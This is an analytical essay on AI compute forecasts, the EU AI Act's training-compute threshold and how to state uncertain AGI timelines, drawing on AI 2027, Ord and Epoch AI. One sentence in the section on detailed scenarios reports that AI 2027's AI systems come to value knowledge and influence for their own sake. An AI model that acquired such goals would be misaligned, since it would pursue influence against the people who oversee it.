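Companies' spending plans are a less reliable guide to future compute than the data centers they have under construction. Fortune (2025) reported in September that OpenAI expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030. OpenAI also announced $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments that year. By February 2026, it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI cuts compute spending target to $600bn by 2030*. In July, OODA Loop (2026) relayed a report that the projection had risen to about $750 billion because of new agreements with cloud providers.

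These figures come mostly from unnamed sources and don't all measure the same thing. Commitments can run beyond 2030, for example, so the fall from $1.4 trillion may be partly a change of definition. The two 2026 projections look more comparable, and they differ by 25% even though they were made only five months apart.

If the extra money bought 25% more computing, that would equal about three months of growth at 2.5x a year. Someone estimating when AI will arrive could ignore the difference, but a company that sells OpenAI electricity or data centre space might need to supply 25% more.

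A shortage of capital could end the growth in compute. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported HSBC's projection that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the funding it needed by 2030. Technology companies can no longer pay for data centres entirely out of their own funds, so investment now depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn. Investors could lose confidence even if AI kept improving.

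A company that stops a training run for safety reasons still has its chips, and may use them to serve customers. The forecast of electricity demand could then be right even if the forecast of training runs was badly wrong.

### How many models will pass a legal threshold?

Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models need closer supervision. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has extra duties. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that a developer may contest the presumption, and that the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk.

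A regulator deciding how many people to hire needs to know how many models will pass the threshold, which requires a forecast of compute rather than ability. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expected the total compute used for AI to grow about 4.1x a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when each tenfold increase in model size received about ten times as much compute in total. The largest model of the year took roughly 5% to 50% of the training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different inputs.

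| Models released by | Above 10^25: median (90% interval) | Above 10^26: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020–2023, and all of the actual counts fell inside its 90% intervals. But they had used data from the same years to set up the model, so this is weaker evidence for their forecasts than they claim when they call it considerable. Farmer and Lafond avoided this overlap in their hindcasts.

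Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. But both forecasts used the same database of notable models, so they would share any error caused by its omissions.

It is hard to find out whether they were right. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models above 10^25, none released after mid-2025. That count is consistent with the forecast, since it is about halfway between the medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. But the list can't be used to test the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens more models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. This is roughly in line with the forecast, but it is another expectation,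 not a count.

Even the count of 33 models is uncertain. Epoch AI has high-precision estimates for only nine of them and calls ten others speculative. It also couldn't rule out that another 22 models belong in the count. Developers often don't publish enough for a direct estimate, so Epoch infers some models' training compute from their benchmark scores, a method whose average error is a factor of 2.2. In a test on Qwen-2.5 72B, the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the legal threshold, but the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. A regulator should therefore count the notifications it receives from developers instead of relying on outsiders' estimates.

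The forecast is still useful for hiring. Its medians imply about 44 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and 2028, and the low and high ends of its ranges imply roughly 26 and 94. That range is wide, but even the low end is too many for a regulator staffed for the handful of models that existed when the EU chose the threshold in 2023. The real workload could be smaller, because some models never reach the European market, or larger, because companies that substantially modify another company's model may have duties too.

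### Raising the line, or moving it

The EU could raise the threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

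A higher threshold would reduce the number of models to supervise, but it would also exempt models with greater abilities. If algorithms have improved at Epoch's estimate of 3x a year, a result that took 10^25 operations in 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026, so models well below the current threshold can now do what the first models above it did. That matters if the EU was worried about those abilities in themselves, but not if it was worried about whatever the most advanced models can do.

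Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, the median would stay at 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with 90% intervals running from 6 to 35. Staffing for those numbers would be much easier for a regulator. But the threshold might cover a model in 2026 and miss its equally dangerous successor in 2029, only because other companies had trained something bigger.

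### More computing after training

Another weakness of a fixed threshold is that developers can also improve a model's results by giving it more *inference compute*, the computing it uses to answer a request. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites evidence that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more compute in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Four such tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more inference compute, would match 81 to 10,000 times more pre-training compute. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations, well below the EU's threshold, uses that much extra inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27.

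That much inference is expensive, so Ord expects people to use it first on a few important tasks. This is not very reassuring if the task is designing a weapon, which requires good answers only a few times.

Ord raises several objections to his own argument. Performance often stops improving after inference compute has grown by a few powers of ten, and going further takes substantial research. The largest models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still need a great deal of compute to train. He concludes that governments needn't abandon compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning, drawing on earlier work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, describe these thresholds as a first filter for picking out models for further scrutiny.

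The replies are persuasive about where to find the most capable models, but they don't show that a model below the threshold is safe. A regulator who treats the threshold as a safety test has misunderstood it.

Data from 2026 are mixed. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6x, so each unit of computing supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work. That makes heavy inference easier for everyone to run. But companies are still concentrating computing in one place, and the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Ord thought this concentration might stop if inference became the main source of progress.

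Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to use a lot of inference. This would make the rule less clear, and clarity is its main virtue. Testing what models can do when given plenty of inference seems better, and EU law already permits the Commission to designate models on that basis. A study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining several benchmarks into one measure of ability for this purpose. Tests take time and skilled people, so regulators still need a way to choose which models to test first, and training compute is a reasonable one.

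### Using compute to decide when to look

Planners could use compute milestones to time safety work and policy reviews. Passing a milestone can start a review of what the models do. This doesn't require claiming that AI will automate research at 10^28 operations, or at any other number.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes that developers notify regulators when they commit the resources for pre-training, and that regulators review the threshold itself at regular intervals. Notification at that stage would give regulators time to prepare tests before the model exists. It would also partly address Ord's concern that a company might keep its best models for internal use, where the EU's rules on marketed models don't apply.

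Suppose a government agrees to review its AI policy when the largest known training run is three times the size of the largest at the last review, or after twelve months, whichever comes first. If training compute grows 4.6x a year, the trend that Epoch extended in its central scenario, the compute trigger comes after about nine months. If spending stalls and compute grows only 1.5x a year, from better chips alone, the trigger would take almost three years, so the review happens at twelve months instead. The time limit matters because better algorithms or more inference could change what AI can do without a larger training run.

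The government should expect that reviews will fairly often find nothing new. It shouldn't call these reviews false alarms or stop holding them, because the trigger was not a prediction that a new ability would appear.

Safety researchers can use the construction dates in a similar way. If a new set of tests takes a year to develop, and a group wants it ready for models trained at Fairwater, it should start by spring 2027. It doesn't need to believe that those models will be transformative. If the site opens late, the group has its tests a few months early, which does little harm. A site of that size may run many separate jobs, so nobody can work out the size of the next training run from the site's capacity alone.

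### A plan with three compute paths

In May 2025, Epoch AI published three scenarios that a planner can adapt. In the low scenario, companies finish the data centres they have started, but disappointing progress stops investment from growing further. In the middle scenario, past trends continue. In the high scenario, investors become convinced that AI is about to automate much of the economy.

| | Low | Middle | High |
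|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models above 10^26 by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| New models in 2030 within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |

Suppose a government supervises models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and one team can review 20 models a year. From 2027 to 2030, about 17 new models a year pass the threshold on the low path, 68 on the middle path and 149 on the high path, so the government would need one, four or eight teams. If it fully reviewed only models within a factor of ten of the largest, in 2030 it would need one team on the low and middle paths and three on the high path. Every path requires at least one team, so it should hire one now. Before the end of 2027, it should use the number of notifications to judge which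 path it is on and decide whether to narrow the rule or pay for more teams.

For electricity, suppose data centres under construction in one region will need 1,000 MW by 2028, and the local utility expects their total demand in 2032 to be 1,200, 2,000 or 4,000 MW on the three paths. The utility should build the first 1,000 MW whichever path demand follows. The middle and high paths both need another 1,000 MW, so it makes sense to secure the land and permits for that now, which costs much less than building the capacity. Only the high path needs the last 2,000 MW, so the utility should wait for developers to sign contracts to pay for that capacity whether or not they use it.

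The same rule for policy reviews applies on all three paths, so nobody has to choose a path beforehand. It produces a review every twelve months if training compute grows 1.5x a year, every nine months at 4.6x, and every seven months at 6x.

The paths should have much less influence on the choice between safety projects that produce results soon and ones that take years. The largest cluster in 2030 costs 33 times more on the high path than on the low one, a difference of about 1.5 orders of magnitude, while the compute requirement in the earlier illustration was uncertain by six orders of magnitude. A funder who knew which path was coming would still not know whether AI would reach the milestone by 2030. She should move money between the two kinds of project mainly in response to evidence about what AI can do, such as a measured change in how much it speeds up programmers.

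## How should an uncertain timeline be stated in public?

Ministers and funders rarely see a forecaster's whole distribution. They are more likely to see a headline or one sentence from an interview, usually with a single year in it. *AI 2027* is the best-documented case of what can go wrong. Its authors published their doubts, but many readers remembered only the title.

### How people read the title

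When Kokotajlo and Lifland began the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026 but recorded months earlier. The whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it.

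The *AI 2027* team warned readers that their timeline was uncertain. Scott Alexander, a co-author, subtitled his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks during 2027, but Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. Twelve months of the story could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. They also wrote two endings, partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident.

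Lifland thinks the name was one reason people focused on the date more than the team had expected. He was glad that many readers came away thinking AGI could arrive quickly. But some took 2027 literally, or were annoyed that it wasn't the authors' median.

The confusion grew after the group released a new model in December 2025. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* called 2027 "a central estimate" of the original scenario, and TechCentral.ie reported that the revision pushed the forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. The delay looks longer or shorter depending on which dates one compares.

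| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | About 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2 to 3 years |
| Superintelligence in the scenario, then in the press | December 2027 | 2034 | 6 to 7 years |

Comparing a mode with a median wasn't the only mistake. The AI Futures Project also complained that several newspapers had attributed the dates on its website to Kokotajlo, when they came from Lifland's settings. The website identified them as Lifland's right beside the graph, but because Kokotajlo is better known, the group made his settings the default. It also admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Forecasters can't count on correcting a date once it is in print. When the group wrote to the publications, only one replied, and it denied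 any error.

Headline writers can also easily drop a forecast's conditions. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues spelled out the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A headline could turn the group's November forecast of 35–65% before 2028 into "experts see even odds of AGI by 2028". If governments then slowed AI down, many people would count the forecast as a failure, even though it had not been tested.

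The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, might cause more confusion. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, so this time the year in the title is a goal, not a forecast. While the group was still writing it, Lifland expected the scenario to have AGI arrive around 2030 by default. But someone who knew only the two titles could reasonably conclude that the group had moved its forecast by thirteen years.

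### Why a detailed story is unlikely to come true

Adding an event to a story can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true. In early 2026, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems also come to value for their own sake things that had been useful in their work, such as knowledge and influence. Lifland recalled that the team gave this perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. If this kind of goal is as likely with an early arrival as with a late one, the chance of both is 2–4%. That estimate excludes the scenario's other events, such as China's theft of the leading model, the leak to the *New York Times* and the committee vote on whether to slow down.

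Finding the theft implausible gives a reader good reason to doubt the story, but hardly any reason to doubt that AGI could arrive by 2027, and even less to doubt that it could arrive by 2035.

Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a realistic story either. In Lifland's example, each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary, so an author who always picks the most likely outcome will include no such events. But the chance of at least one in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more of these surprises, though each one would have given critics another improbable event to attack.

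The detail is still useful. The authors had to decide what each government and company would do next, which raised questions they might have missed in a general argument. Other people can say exactly where they disagree and can compare the story with events, as the group did when it graded its predictions for 2025. The authors also use the scenario for a role-playing exercise, which they had run more than 30 times when they wrote the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. The exercise starts in April 2027 of the story because they consider that the last point "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Some groups of players then end up in a world war, while in others the governments barely react.

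Lifland also hoped that a scenario would feel more real to people than an abstract argument. That is a fair aim, but readers may find a story more believable as it becomes more detailed, even though added detail makes it less likely. He says the team tried to choose the most likely option for the main points, such as the timing and the degree of government involvement, and then filled in details they knew were improbable. Scenario writers should tell readers which points are their best guesses and which are improbable details, and should print the probability of the broad outcome next to the title.

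### Dates given in words

Dario Amodei's early 2025 predictions have a different weakness, because he gave years but no probabilities. Toby Ord quotes two of them in his Forethought essay. In January, Amodei called 2026–2027 "most likely" for AI smarter than almost all humans. A month later, he wrote that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

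"Most likely" could mean that he thought the chance was above 50%, or only that no other two-year period was more likely. "Possibly" is weaker than either meaning. He may have become less confident within a month, had a slightly different milestone in mind, or picked another word. A percentage in each statement would have settled the question.

Amodei's claim about 2030 was bolder than his claim about 2026–2027. If "almost certainly" meant 95%, he left a 5% chance for anything later than 2030. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 left 37% for dates after January 2033. The milestones aren't identical, but Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, was apparently much less sure of an early arrival than Amodei had been. Someone who compared only "2027" with "2026–2027" would think they agreed.

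Amodei didn't mention a slowdown in either statement, and he has since called for the leading laboratories to slow down. If they do, and AI of this kind arrives in 2032, critics will say he was wrong. He could answer that he had been predicting what would happen without a slowdown, and nobody could settle the argument from what he wrote.

### Deadlines and shrugs

Ord objects to naming a year mainly because he thinks most people will treat it as a deadline, even if academics hope they will understand it as a median. If that year comes and the event hasn't happened, people may dismiss whoever named the year, along with everyone who holds similar views. He expects some of this in 2027, because many people heard about the scenario and many reporters presented it as a sharp prediction. If transformative AI then arrives in 2035, people who work on its risks could have lost much of their influence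 by the time they need it most.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can suffer this. If she gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, the year will pass without it four times out of five. The group's November forecast makes the title look much better than it did in January, but it still gives a 35–65% chance that 2027 ends without such AI, assuming nobody slows it down.

It is right to warn people about something that is only 20% likely, and this is a good reason to talk about an early date such as 2027. But "a one in five chance by the end of 2027" gives the same warning as the date alone, and it won't have been proved false if the event hasn't happened by then.

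Ord also thinks single numbers make people seem to disagree when they don't. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says it is more likely to take ten to twenty. Both are right on Ord's own distribution, because the first describes a serious possibility and the second describes what is most probable.

The opposite worry is that people will hear a wide range as "no idea" and ignore it. Ord accepted that summary from his imaginary policymaker, but a real, busy minister might stop listening. *AI 2027*, which has a specific year in its title, did get attention. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read it, and Lifland put its reception at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. We can't tell how much of this was due to the year, because the scenario was also unusually readable. Lifland thinks Alexander's rewriting was probably a very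 large part of its success.

Experiments offer some reassurance that people will still trust a source that states its uncertainty, but less that they will pay attention to it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read factual claims about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with the uncertainty given as a numerical range, described in words or left out. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was described in words.

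This suggests that a forecaster should say "2027 to after 2050" rather than "there is a lot of uncertainty". But the experiments were about facts such as official statistics, where the true value already exists and the range is usually modest. An 80% interval of more than two decades expresses much more uncertainty. The researchers also measured trust soon after people read the claim, so the results can't show how people will feel about a forecaster years later, when a date has passed. Readers may also trust a range without acting on it.

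Forecasters could instead adopt a standard vocabulary of probability, as a reader of the AI Futures Project's clarification suggested. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, already has one, in which "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested it on 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the numerical range beside the word brought the estimates closer to the official meaning, and the pattern was much the same across countries.

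In an earlier experiment, Budescu and colleagues found that people misjudged the terms even when they had access to the IPCC's definitions, so publishing a glossary isn't enough. This result probably applies to AI forecasts better than the finding about trust, because it concerns how people understand ordinary words. If Amodei meant 95% by "almost certainly" and his readers took it to mean 75%, they would think he gave dates after 2030 a 25% chance instead of 5%. Writing the number next to the word would prevent most of this misunderstanding.

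### Rewriting "around 2030"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" was what he said these days. It is honest, but a reader can't tell what will arrive, or whether the uncertainty covers three years or thirty. He had published enough by the end of January 2026 to replace it with this:

> In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo forecast when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gave a 10% chance that this happens by some date in 2027, a 50% chance by December 2030, and a 90% chance only by some date after 2050. He gave a 28% chance that it happens before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029. The forecast does not consistently account for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. It is uncertain mainly because nobody knows how sharply progress will accelerate. A lasting change in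 how fast AI time horizons grow would move these dates.

The 28% is Ord's reading of Kokotajlo's published curve, and the other figures are Kokotajlo's own. The presidential term is useful for someone lobbying the present administration, but a student choosing a doctorate would want the chance within five years. The reason for doubt is the acceleration setting, which can move the date from the group's model by two decades. The last sentence names something that changed Kokotajlo's mind in April.

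The sentence about slowdowns is awkward because the group hadn't settled the question in January. A forecaster writing now should either assume that nobody deliberately slows AI, and say so in the same sentence as the dates, or give an overall chance that accounts for a possible slowdown. Giving both is better, because the difference shows a minister how much the forecaster expects policy to matter.

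Keeping each statement to one milestone is also safer. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put his median for an automated coder at 2032 and his median for AGI at 2035, but warned that he didn't expect a three-year gap between them. His median for the gap was only 1.25 years. Both steps have a small chance of taking very long, and adding them together pushes the later median back by more than the typical gap. Readers who subtract one median from the other will therefore think he expects a much slower transition than he does.

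A reporter with room for one sentence could write that Kokotajlo saw more than a one in four chance of such AI before 2029 and a one in ten chance that it would come after 2050 or never. Giving both probabilities makes it hard for anyone to reduce the forecast to a single year.

Kokotajlo no longer holds the January view, so the date at the top matters. A forecaster who revises a statement like this one should keep the same milestone, conditions and percentiles, and print the old figures beside the new ones. Reporters in January would then have had both medians.
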